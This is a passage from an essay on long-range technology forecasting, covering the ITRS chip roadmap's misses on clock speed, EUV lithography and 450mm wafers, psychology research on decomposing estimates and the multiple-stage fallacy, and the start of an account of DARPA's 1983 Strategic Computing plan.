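The committee could argue that it had never promised these speeds. The 2001 ITRS called it a "serious mistake" to read every number, including those in red cells, as "on the road to sure implementation". Kahng listed "'Requirement' vs. 'Prediction'" among the tensions in making a roadmap in his lecture. Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* (2008) said that key targets for performance and leakage drove the transistor projections.

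Kahng's account of the 2007 revision is the best evidence for this defence. Clock speeds in products were already flattening, and the design group considered a model with no growth. It rejected that model because it felt that a flat line would stall improvements in devices and circuits that other kinds of chips needed. So the 8% figure was at least partly an incentive, and it is a mistake to score it as what the group expected.

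Robert Dennard was later asked whether the numbers before 2007 had been failed predictions or ambitious targets. He replied that he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", and added that betting against Moore's law had often been a losing game. His second point helps explain why the committee was reluctant to forecast a slowdown in clock speed. It had repeatedly forecast a slower pace for feature size, and the industry had proved it wrong.

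The defence is only partly convincing. The 2001 ITRS also described its table entries as "current best estimates" of when each technology would arrive, so readers had some reason to treat them as forecasts. The clock speeds were also not strict requirements, because processors kept improving without reaching them. The 2007 ITRS noted that better architecture and software were providing the gains that had once come from shrinking transistors.

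Calling the roadmap's numbers targets explains why each was optimistic, but not why the committee published them together. Even ambitious targets have to be compatible with one another. A research manager in 2005 who took the roadmap's clock speed, voltage and power for 2016 as three separate goals would have been funding work towards a chip that nobody knew how to design.

### One limit across separate tables

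The heat a chip gives off depends on its clock speed, voltage, leakage and how many transistors are switching. The roadmap's design group modelled clock speed, its device group worked on transistor delay and leakage, and its packaging group handled power delivery and cooling. Each group could reasonably defend its own numbers. The combined forecast was wrong because every improvement drew on the same power budget, so progress on one part left less power for the others.

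A forecaster who splits a problem into parts can easily miss that the parts compete for one limited resource. Such parts limit each other, unlike steps that a single breakthrough would complete together. Faster clocks and more transistors were each feasible, but a chip could not have as much of both as the roadmap's tables forecast.

In its 2000 update the ITRS acknowledged inconsistencies between the working groups' tables and the overall ones. Between 1998 and 2001 the design group argued for putting all the models on one software platform so that people could check them against each other. A program called GTX provided such a platform for some years, but by 2013, according to Kahng, nobody maintained it. Software could not have caught this error by itself, because someone first had to decide that power was a fixed limit and not one more problem for engineers to solve.

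According to the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), processor designers must now find the best performance within a given power budget, which for a mobile phone is a few watts. The 2005 committee could also have started from a power budget, using its own figures. From its 5.2 GHz for 2005, with 198 watts and 0.8 volts allowed in 2016, the formula gives about 11.7 GHz if the switched capacitance stays constant. That is still twice what IBM achieved, but less than a third of the 39.7 GHz that the committee published.

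## Extreme ultraviolet lithography and other steps with no known solution

The ITRS marked hard steps by colouring the cells in its tables. White meant that manufacturable solutions existed and engineers were optimizing them, yellow meant that solutions were known, and red meant that nobody knew of any. The committee hoped that research would turn red cells yellow and then white in later editions.

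The 2001 ITRS explained that a red cell in its tables could mean either of two things. Some red cells held values that the experts agreed the industry would eventually reach, perhaps late, though they had little confidence in any method proposed so far. Others held values that they agreed the industry would never reach, because a workaround would make them irrelevant or because progress would end.

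### The Red Brick Wall

The 1999 edition listed so many unsolved problems at the 100-nanometre generation that the committee warned of a "Red Brick Wall", which could stop chips from shrinking by 2005. The 2001 edition moved that date up to 2003 because the industry now expected to reach the same feature size, and the same problems, sooner. Chips kept shrinking, however, and by 2004 chipmakers were producing 90-nanometre memory chips.

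One problem was that current leaked through the insulating layer under the transistor's gate. By 2001 this layer was less than 2 nanometres thick. The 2001 edition proposed replacing the usual silicon oxide with a "high-κ" material, in which the gate's voltage has a stronger effect. A material with five times the κ can be five times as thick and control the transistor equally well, and a thicker layer leaks far less. The committee expected chipmakers to need such materials from about 2005, first in low-power chips for portable devices.

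Intel brought high-κ gates into volume production in 2007, in fast processors for servers and desktop computers. The committee had identified the right step, but expected it about two years too early and in the wrong product. The wall was a real problem, but the committee placed it at the wrong feature size. Chipmakers got past 100 nanometres with the old insulator by tolerating more leakage, and the new materials let them continue afterwards.

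### What EUV does and why it was hard

A lithography machine shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the chip's pattern, and focuses the image onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. ITRS's *Lithography* (2005) gives the formula for the smallest half-pitch *R* that a machine can print in one exposure:

*R* = *k*₁ × *λ* / *NA*

Here *λ* is the wavelength of the light, and *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses. The factor *k*₁ depends on the resist, the mask and how well the factory controls its process, and cannot fall below 0.25. The 2005 chapter planned for values down to 0.28, which gives the following limits.

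| Method | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | Smallest half-pitch (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraviolet light in air | 193 | 0.93 | 58 |
| Shorter ultraviolet | 157 | 0.93 | 47 |
| 193 nm light through water | 193 | 1.35 | 40 |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 | 0.33 | 11 |

In a single exposure, EUV machines struggle in practice to print half-pitches below about 18 nanometres, but that is still less than half the smallest half-pitch any earlier method could print. *Progress report engineers take the EUV lithography challenge*, from the optics society SPIE, gives this advantage as the reason the industry kept paying for the technology despite its problems. A method with so much room for improvement could serve several generations of chips.

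Most of the problems arise because almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror is a stack of alternating silicon and molybdenum layers and reflects only about 70% of the light, according to the industry site SemiWiki. After eight mirrors, less than 6% is left (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058).

The light source therefore has to be very bright, or each wafer takes so long to expose that the machine never pays for itself. The usual design produces the light by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin. ITRS's *Lithography* (2009) called for more than 180 watts of EUV light. Two years later, ITRS's *Lithography* (2011) repeated the figure and still listed source power as the most prominent concern. SemiWiki later reported that the best source produced 80 watts.

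The 2009 chapter also required errors in the mirrors' shape to be less than 0.1 nanometres, which is smaller than an atom. Engineers met this requirement. Hogan (2019) reported in *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Is – Finally – Ready* that Bernd Geh of the optics company Carl Zeiss put the accuracy of a single mirror at about 0.05 nanometres, compared with about 200 nanometres for a high-end camera lens.

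An EUV mask is a patterned mirror. A bump 3 nanometres high and 20 wide, buried in its layers, can spoil every chip printed from it, and in 2009 nobody had equipment that could find such bumps. Older masks have a transparent cover, called a pellicle, that keeps dust out of focus, but a pellicle over an EUV mask absorbs some of the light. IRDS's *Lithography* (2020), from the IEEE roadmap that succeeded the ITRS, reports that EUV pellicles had become available but still slowed the machines significantly. The industry had already started production by then, so it did not need a complete solution to this problem.

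### The date that kept moving

In a keynote reported by SemiWiki, Wally Rhines, then head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, showed how the expected date for EUV had slipped. The table compares his dates with those in the ITRS lithography chapters, including *Lithography* (2001), *Lithography* (2003) and *Lithography* (2007). Before 2011, these chapters tied EUV to a half-pitch, which their tables convert into a year.

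| Forecast made in | Rhines's date | ITRS, earliest | ITRS, more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | – | 2007 | 2010 |
| 2003 | 2009 | 2010 | 2013 |
| 2005 | 2011 | 2010 | 2013 |
| 2006 (Rhines), 2007 (ITRS) | 2013 | 2013 | 2016 |
| 2011 | – | 2014, if everything else was ready | – |
| Later | 2015 | – | – |

EUV entered volume production around 2019. Hogan writes that speakers at an industry conference in February 2019 declared it ready. The 2020 IRDS reports that chipmakers were "finally" using it in high volume, after it had been on roadmaps since 2001.

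Rhines's dates roughly match the ITRS chapters, but for 2003 he gives an earlier date than the ITRS did. According to the 2003 chapter, EUV or one of its rivals might appear in 2010, "although more likely later". Intel was more optimistic at the time and planned to use EUV in 2009.

In four successive editions, from 2001 to 2007, the more likely date was always eight to ten years away. The true wait shrank from 18 years to 12 over the same period, so the forecasts became more accurate, but only because the predicted date kept moving later as time passed. The 2011 edition was less accurate than the 2007 edition, even though manufacturers were already taking delivery of trial machines. The committee expected mass production within three years, but it took about eight. As with the forecasts for memory cells, more recent evidence did not improve the forecast.

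These dates largely reflect when the committee thought older methods would run out, rather than when EUV would be ready. They slipped by a generation each time engineers extended the older methods by one. In 2001 the committee judged that conventional optical methods could not print a 45-nanometre half-pitch, which was due in 2010, so something new had to be ready by then. By 2003 it thought optical methods might print 45 nanometres but not 32, so the deadline moved to 2013. By 2007 it expected them to print 32 as well, and EUV's more likely date became 2016.

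Part of the delay was harmless because the industry did not yet need EUV, but the rest reflected a failure to foresee how difficult EUV would be. In 2011 the committee wrote that non-optical lithography "must be introduced" when flash memory reached 22 nanometres, which it expected in 2013. EUV was not ready then because its light sources were still too weak.

By that time some experts doubted that it ever would be. The lithographer Lars Liebmann had told a conference that EUV was less advanced than X-ray lithography had been when engineers gave up on it. The SemiWiki article, "EUV Slips a Year Per Year…Or More", predicted that EUV would never work economically. Extrapolating the delays would have led to the same wrong conclusion. It was hard to tell from the available evidence whether a red cell would turn white late or never.

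### How chips kept shrinking without it

The industry relied on two methods until EUV was ready, and neither appears in the 2001 edition's chart of lithography options. The first was immersion, which fills the gap between the lens and the wafer with water. Light has a shorter wavelength in water, so 193-nanometre light behaves as if its wavelength were about 134 nanometres. That is shorter than the 157-nanometre wavelength that the 2001 chart listed as the next step, and immersion needed far fewer new materials. The 2003 edition noted that immersion might make 157-nanometre machines unnecessary, and the 2005 edition dropped them.

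The second was multiple patterning, which gets around the formula's limit by building a dense pattern in several stages. In the simplest version, the factory prints every other line, etches those lines into the chip, and then prints the remaining lines in the gaps. In another version, it prints one set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film, and then removes the original lines, leaving two narrow lines of film for each one. According to Arnold, in *EUV Lithography*, doing this once takes immersion from about 40 nanometres to 20, and doing it twice takes it to 10. Arnold worked for ASML, the company that makes the EUV machines.

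These methods kept feature sizes close to the schedule set in 2001. That year's table ended with a half-pitch of 22 nanometres in 2016, and extending it at the same rate gives about 17 nanometres for 2018. The 2020 IRDS lists 18 nanometres for 2018, for both DRAM and the wiring of logic chips. Chipmakers produced that logic generation in two versions, one with EUV and one with immersion alone. The extended schedule was within a few months of the right date for a feature size 17 years ahead, even though the committee had believed optical lithography would fail three generations earlier.

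The chart did much worse on the steps themselves. It listed seven new methods for features of 65 nanometres and below:

| Method in the 2001 chart | What happened |
|---|---|
| 157 nm light | Dropped by the 2005 edition |
| EUV | In volume production around 2019 |
| Electron projection | Gone from the options by 2005 |
| Proximity electron lithography | Gone from the options by 2005 |
| X-rays | Dropped by the 2003 edition |
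| Ion beams | Dropped by the 2003 edition |
| Maskless writing | No known work on mass production by 2020 |

Only one of the seven reached mass production, about 12 years after the earliest date the chart allowed. But the 2001 edition stated that its lists of solutions were illustrative and incomplete, and that its purpose was to identify barriers and when the industry would meet them. The committee came closer by that standard, since it expected optical lithography to fail at 45 nanometres and a single exposure with immersion reached its limit at 40.

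The workarounds raised manufacturing costs, which half-pitch does not measure. The 2009 chapter estimated that printing a layer in two passes cost about twice as much as printing it in one. Each further pass adds masks, etching and deposition, and the patterns have to line up more precisely. Moore's original argument was about the cost of each component, so a chip could stay on the roadmap's size schedule while its maker got less of the economic benefit. Someone who scored only feature sizes would miss this effect of the delay to EUV.

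### The wafer that nobody wanted to pay for

The 2001 edition forecast volume production on 450-millimetre wafers around 2013. The committee chose that date mainly because it was 12 years after the move to 300-millimetre wafers and left three years to learn from a change in transistor design expected around 2010. The edition also said it was "far from clear" whether manufacturers could grow such large silicon crystals at a reasonable cost.

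A 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one. Many machines treat the whole wafer at once, so a larger wafer lowers their cost per chip. But lithography machines expose one field at a time, so they need more time for a larger wafer. The 2005 lithography chapter put lithography and the associated measurements at 30–40% of manufacturing cost. If we take 35% and assume every other step costs the same for a wafer of either size, the cost per square centimetre falls to 0.35 + 0.65 / 2.25, or 64% of what it was. The real saving would have been smaller, because larger machines cost more.

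Toolmakers would have had to redesign every machine in the factory for 450mm wafers, and much of the benefit would have gone to chipmakers. The 2011 lithography chapter listed suppliers' return on investment as a problem but still described the transition as scheduled. *What Happened To 450mm?* reports that chipmakers wanted pilot lines by 2016 and volume production by 2018. Intel, TSMC and Samsung had all pushed for the change. Then every major toolmaker and contract chipmaker except Intel paused to reassess, and the industry put the plans on hold.

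The industry finished EUV even though it posed harder technical problems than larger wafers, probably because the alternative to EUV kept getting worse. Without EUV, chipmakers had to add more passes for each new generation, which strengthened the case for it. They could do without larger wafers by building more factories for the existing size. A forecaster who ranked the two steps in 2001 by technical difficulty alone would probably have put them in the wrong order.

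### Node names and the end of the ITRS

The last edition of the ITRS, published in 2016 as ITRS 2.0, changed how the groups worked together. According to ITRS's *Lithography* (2015), the lithographers' job included telling the team responsible for shrinking chips what lithography could and could not do, so that the overall roadmap would stay within those limits. IEEE's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) then replaced the ITRS.

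Meanwhile, node names had come to match chip dimensions even less closely than they did for Intel's "22-nanometre" chips of 2011. The 2020 IRDS puts the names in quotation marks and lists the actual sizes beside them. The figures after 2020 are forecasts.

| Year | Node name | Half-pitch of the finest wiring (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | "7" | 18 |
| 2020 | "5" | 15 |
| 2022 | "3" | 12 |
| 2025 | "2.1" | 10 |
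| 2028 | "1.5" | 8 |
| 2031 | "1.0 eq" | 8 |
| 2034 | "0.7 eq" | 8 |

From 2018 to 2034, the number in the node name falls to a tenth of its starting value, while the half-pitch falls by only a little more than half and stops changing in 2028. If both shrank to 0.7 times their size every three years, the half-pitch would reach 2.7 nanometres by 2034 and the name would go from 7 to about 1.0. The planned name of "0.7" is slightly ahead of that schedule, but the planned half-pitch is three times as large as it would be at that rate.

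The error from scoring the 2001 roadmap by node names also grew, from about five years for Intel's 2011 chips to more than seven years for the "7" node of 2018. The 2018 error is that large because the roadmap's half-pitch trend does not reach 7 nanometres until about 2025 or 2026.

The newer names have a reasonable justification. Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip, and the half-pitch was just a convenient way to track it. The IRDS projects that designers will start stacking logic devices in 2031, which adds transistors without narrowing any features. The "eq" stands for "equivalent", and the 2001 ITRS had already used the term "equivalent scaling" for gains that came from new materials. But a half-pitch can be checked with a microscope, whereas an equivalent size depends on a conversion chosen by the company selling the chip.

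A roadmap can also look more achievable because its requirements have changed. In 2017 the IRDS lithography group singled out a new kind of vertical transistor as a challenge. By 2020 that transistor was no longer in the plan, so its difficult dimensions had disappeared from the tables, although nobody had found a way to make them. Other cells improved because of real progress. After EUV entered production, the group coloured features white if one EUV exposure could print them and yellow if they needed two. Anyone comparing the number of red cells between editions therefore has to separate solved problems from dropped requirements.

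## Experiments on splitting a forecast into parts

Psychologists can test whether splitting a question into parts improves the answers. They give one group the whole question and another group the same question in parts, then compare both sets of answers with the truth. Nobody can run a similar test on the chip industry's forecasts, because that would mean repeating its history without the working groups and their tables. Psychologists have mostly asked about quantities, probabilities and everyday errands, so their results are better evidence on how people judge the parts of a problem than on whether anyone can foresee a hard step 15 years ahead.

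### Estimating unfamiliar quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students at the Wharton business school questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half of the students answered directly. The others estimated the US population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the packs each Polaroid owner used in a year, and the share of that film that was colour. Dividing the population by the family size gives the number of families, and multiplying that by the other four estimates gives the answer.

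The researchers scored each answer by its error ratio, the larger of the estimate and the truth divided by the smaller. If the truth is 10, answers of 2 and 50 both score 5. They made 13 comparisons across three groups of students and five questions. The students who split the question into parts had the lower median error in 11 of these, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. Splitting helped most when the students knew little about the subject. It made almost no difference when they estimated the number of American families, but when they estimated the pounds of tobacco produced in a year, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the answers built from parts.

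MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found in *Judgmental Decomposition* that splitting an estimate into parts could also make it less accurate. They put ten questions to 280 people, again randomly assigning them to answer directly or in parts. The table gives the average (geometric mean) error ratios.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | True answer | Direct | In parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
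| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
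| Bushels of wheat per year, worldwide | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

On the six large quantities, splitting reduced the error by a factor of about 4.7, the geometric mean of the ratios between the two columns. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain as roughly 20-fold, but that figure is the median difference between the columns. Even 4.7 may be too high, because the average error of 1.9 listed for people who estimated car accidents in parts looks like a mistake. The spread of answers reported for that question implies an average error of at least 2.7. Without that question, the gain is a factor of about 2.9. On the four small quantities, splitting roughly doubled the error.

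Splitting the question about Argentine immigrants went wrong because people disagreed about each part as much as others disagreed about the whole, and their errors did not cancel out. Half of them misjudged even the US population, the starting point of the calculation, by a factor of about two or more. Errors in the same direction compound when the parts are multiplied. Two parts that are each 20% too high make the result 44% too high, and six such parts make it about three times the correct value.

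MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that splitting an estimate helps when people are very unsure of a large quantity and can estimate its parts more accurately than the whole. The date of a distant AI milestone is uncertain, but the parts may be no easier to estimate, since the date of a hard step can be at least as uncertain as the date of the final goal.

The experimenters had also chosen the parts, whereas forecasters have to choose their own. In a small trial, Armstrong and his colleagues gave 11 students a ready-made split and asked 11 others to make one themselves. The students who made their own did worse on both questions, although the differences were too small to rule out chance.

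Splitting forecasts into parts improved calibration only slightly. People who answered directly expected 38.9% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but 10.9% did. Those who worked in parts expected 32.6%, and 9.0% did. Splitting reduced overconfidence from 28 percentage points to 23.6 only by making people less confident, since it didn't bring more of their answers within 10% of the truth.

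### Missing branches

The parts in these experiments always added up to a complete answer. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested what happens when some parts are missing. They used a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, and asked people to imagine 100 occasions on which a car would not start. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some people received a version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. If they had noticed the gap, they would have moved the missing cases into "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results for students and professional mechanics.

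| | Students | Mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Number who saw the full and the pruned tree | 93 and 29 | 13 and 16 |
| "All other problems", full tree | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| The same plus the three missing branches | 46.8% | 44.1% |
| "All other problems", pruned tree | 14.0% | 21.5% |

The students moved only about a sixth of the removed causes' share into "all other problems" and spread the rest over the causes they could still see. Students made a similar error with a different version of the tree, which left out the battery, fuel and engine branches. They gave "all other problems" 22.7% when 61.1% would have been consistent.

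Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive as the students. But in their data the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share, which suggests they did better than that description implies. The samples were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by missing branches, though still biased.

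A forecaster who adds "unforeseen obstacles" to a list of steps will therefore probably give it too little weight. Specialists should do better than outsiders, but the specialists who built the chip roadmap's clock-speed model included no limit on total power.

One explanation for the fault-tree result is that people forget causes they cannot see. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen suggest another, that people start by giving every listed possibility an equal probability and then adjust too little. In five studies, judged probabilities depended on how the researchers divided the possibilities, and even leading experts in decision analysis showed the effect. This cannot fully explain the car experiment, because an equal share among the pruned tree's four categories would have been 25%, and the students gave "all other problems" only 14%. *Revisiting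 Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a registered replication of related work, supports the effect but finds that it depends more on context than expected.

If Fox and Clemen are right, the probabilities people give depend on how a question divides up the possible dates. A survey that offers "before 2030", "2030 to 2040" and "after 2040" should draw a lower total probability for the years before 2030 than one that lists each of those years separately.

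### Lists of ways something could happen

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) generalizes this dependence on wording. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Naming specific ways something could happen makes it seem more likely, and naming specific alternatives makes it seem less likely. When people judge several exclusive possibilities one at a time, their probabilities tend to add up to more than the probability they give to all the possibilities taken together.

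For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by 2030. If asked separately about three mutually exclusive routes to it, the same person might answer 20%, 15% and 10%, which adds up to 45%, despite having learned nothing new. A possibly related puzzle is that AI researchers in surveys give much later dates for the automation of all occupations than for the automation of all tasks.

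Adding up alternative routes to a goal causes this inflation, whereas each required step lowers the estimate. Two people with the same knowledge can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one lists routes and the other lists obstacles.

Naming examples of an event can lower its judged probability as well as raise it. Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" to be less likely than death from disease. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas describe this result in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* and explain that a list can narrow attention to the items on it. If those items are weak examples, the whole seems less likely.

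### Breaking down a schedule

People usually expect to finish a task sooner than they do, even when they know similar tasks took longer. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In 2004 Kruger and Evans proposed that people overlook parts of the task, and that listing them should help. In one experiment they asked people how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Those who first listed everyone they were buying for gave longer estimates. According to the productivity company Full Focus, Kruger and Evans ran five experiments in all, in which breaking tasks down made estimates longer and more accurate, especially for complicated tasks.

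Later researchers found that the effect depends on which parts people list. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry in a word processor. Students whose instructions mentioned italics and boldface, which are quick to apply, gave shorter estimates than those given no details. Students whose instructions mentioned special phonetic characters gave the longest estimates, but these were not reliably longer than those of the group given no details.

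The position of the named step also mattered. The same researchers asked 101 students to imagine coming home from a run and getting ready for a date. Students gave longer estimates when the question mentioned an early step, taking off their running clothes, than when it mentioned a late one, putting on the clothes they had chosen. The researchers think people imagine the steps after the named one in more detail than the steps before it. Naming steps that people would have thought of anyway did not change their estimates.

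Other attempts to use the method have had mixed results. Huang (2021) asked online workers to break down a to-do list and found no reduction in the planning fallacy. Carney (2023) found that breaking a task down lengthened estimates only when people saw the uncertainty as a matter of chance, but had not yet tested whether the longer estimates were more accurate.

Detailed planning can even make people more optimistic. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes another Christmas-shopping study in his essay *Planning Fallacy*. People who planned where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. On average, both groups finished three days before. People who list recipients see how much work there is, while people who plan their shopping picture how it will go if nothing interferes.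 A technology roadmap contains both a list of the work and a plan for how it will go.

The same essay reports a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They had also said that they usually finished such work one day before the deadline, so a forecast based on their own record would have been almost exactly right. Anyone who dates a milestone step by step can likewise check the dates against how long comparable steps took in the past, if there are any.

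### The arithmetic of chained steps

If a goal requires six independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success by a given date, the chance that all six succeed by then is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If the forecaster overlooked two more such steps, the actual chance would be about 6%.

Steps are rarely independent, however. Suppose there is an even chance that research conditions turn out well, in which case each step has a 90% chance, or badly, in which case each has 50%. The average chance for any one step is still 70%. But the chance that all six succeed is now

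½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.5⁶ ≈ 27%,

more than twice the earlier figure. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, it would be 70%.

A second route to the goal also raises the overall chance of success. With two independent routes, each with six steps that have a 70% chance of working, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 22%. A back-up method for every step helps more. If each back-up has a 50% chance of working when the main method fails, the chance of completing each step rises to 85%, and the chance of completing all six rises to 38%. This is roughly what happened in lithography, where immersion and multiple patterning replaced the methods on the 2001 chart.

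Durations behave differently from probabilities, and adding the median durations of a project's steps can give too short a forecast. Suppose a project has five successive steps, each with a median duration of one year. Each step can finish at most one year early but can overrun by many years. A common model for this is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. If that curve has a standard deviation (sigma) of 1, half of all steps take less than a year, but about one in six takes more than 2.7 years. These overruns raise the mean to e^0.5, or 1.65 years per step, so the mean total is 8.2 years, compared with five years from adding the medians.

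The median total is about seven years, and the project has about a one-in-four chance of finishing within five. A planner who added up unbiased median estimates for each step would therefore be late about three times in four. Positive correlation between the steps would leave the mean at 8.2 years but make very short and very long projects more common.

Adding durations is correct only when each step has to wait for the one before it. If five teams could work on the five steps at the same time, the project would take as long as its slowest step, which has a median of 3.1 years if the steps' durations are independent. If a roadmap doesn't show which steps depend on which, readers have to guess at a total between three and seven years.

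### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, Nate Silver's article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom" gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Multiplying six stages at 50% each gives 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky used the article as his main example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, which is making an event look unlikely by listing many stages it must pass through and multiplying their probabilities.

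Yudkowsky identified three errors. The main one, as quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is multiplying absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones. The probability of each later stage should assume that every earlier stage has succeeded. If Trump had already survived five stages, for example, Silver would have been wrong about him. In the six-step example above, five successes would mean that research conditions had almost certainly turned out well, so the chance of the sixth is 88%. Someone who enters 70% has ignored the evidence from the earlier successes.

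The other two errors are overlooking alternative routes and avoiding probabilities close to 100%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the last with prediction markets, which by late March 2016 gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That corresponds to roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did. A cautious forecaster who finds 90% overconfident and never goes above 80% for any stage can push the probability of any event below 11% by dividing it into ten stages.

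Critics of the term reply that multiplying conditional probabilities is correct and that no better method exists for an event that requires several things to happen. They think Yudkowsky describes ways of doing the calculation badly, and that the word "fallacy" lets people dismiss an estimate for having stages without finding a mistake in any of them. A forecaster can also err in the opposite direction, making an event look too likely by listing many ways it could happen and giving each a modest chance. Tversky and Koehler measured this inflation.

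The critics are right about the mathematics, and Yudkowsky's three errors are worth checking for, but it is much less clear how often forecasters make them. Silver's article is a single case, and events with a true 2% chance do happen one time in fifty. A proper test would compare many forecasts made in stages with direct forecasts of the same events.

### Milestones as evidence

A forecaster can also use a milestone to decide when to change a forecast, without multiplying its probability by others. Suppose a goal has a 40% chance of being reached by 2035, and a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. The milestone is informative if the goal's chance would rise to 60% with it and fall to 20% without it. As a consistency check, the average of these two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must equal the original forecast (½ × 60% + ½ × 20% = 40%). For a well-calibrated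 forecaster, waiting to see whether the milestone arrives would cut the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.20. If the conditional forecasts were instead 41% and 39%, even an impressive milestone would barely change the forecast.

*Conditional Trees* (2024) describes a method the Forecasting Research Institute built on this idea. The institute's researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The interviews produced 75 questions whose answers would change the participants' views on AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would shift their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

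The panel had only eight people, and the researchers measured how far forecasters expected to change their minds, not whether the change would make them more accurate. But the method avoids the problem of the missing branch, because an incomplete list of informative questions is still useful, while omitting a required step from a list of steps makes the probability wrong.

### When to split a forecast

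Splitting is most likely to help when:

- people are very unsure of the whole but have data or experience on each part;
- the parts remind them of work they would otherwise have left out;
- each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded;
- they add up durations using the full range for each step, and only for steps that must follow one another.

It is most likely to mislead when:

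- one of the parts is a hard step, whose date is as much a guess as the date of the whole;
- the list looks complete, so "everything else" gets too small a share;
- the parts share a cause or draw on the same limited resource, but the forecaster treats them as independent;
- the goal can be reached without some of the listed steps;
- the person who wrote the list already had a conclusion in mind and chose whether to count routes or obstacles.

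## DARPA's ten-year plan for machine intelligence, 1983 to 1993

In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-term research for the US military, published a plan to build a new generation of intelligent machines within about ten years. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) gives dates for advances in machine vision, speech recognition, language understanding and computer hardware, and ties them to three military applications:

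- an autonomous land vehicle that could scout up to 50 kilometres across country;
- a "pilot's associate" that would talk with a fighter pilot, monitor the aircraft and help with tactics;
- a battle management system that would help a naval commander to guess the enemy's intentions, compare options and write orders.

DARPA budgeted $50 million for 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, and expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of the programme, puts the eventual cost at about $1 billion.

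### From applications to components

The planners started with the applications and worked backwards. Each application set requirements for functions such as vision and speech, those functions set requirements for computers, and the computers set requirements for chips. DARPA called this "pull". The chip roadmap's working groups also worked backwards from a goal, but their goal continued a trend that had held for decades, while nobody had built anything like DARPA's three applications.

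DARPA wanted the land vehicle to drive at up to 60 km/h. To plan its route at that speed, it would need an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. The planners estimated that it would need 6,500 rules and have to apply rules 7,000 times a second. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules on average and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle's vision system would have to execute 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 to 40 million. The equipment had to fit into 15 cubic feet and run on less than a kilowatt.

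The planners got these figures by scaling up results from laboratory experiments. One experimental robot needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved along a corridor. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers nearly 17 metres a second, so the same calculations would have to run about 15,000 times as fast. This kind of arithmetic gives the computing speed an existing method would need, assuming the method would also work outdoors.

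Even the hardware would be hard to build. DARPA expected ordinary processors to get only 20–30% faster each year, which would make them 6 to 14 times as fast after a decade. The vision system needed at least 250 times the speed of the best machines of 1983. The rest had to come from parallel computers, which divide a task among many processors, and researchers had very little experience building or programming them.

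### Milestones with and without numbers

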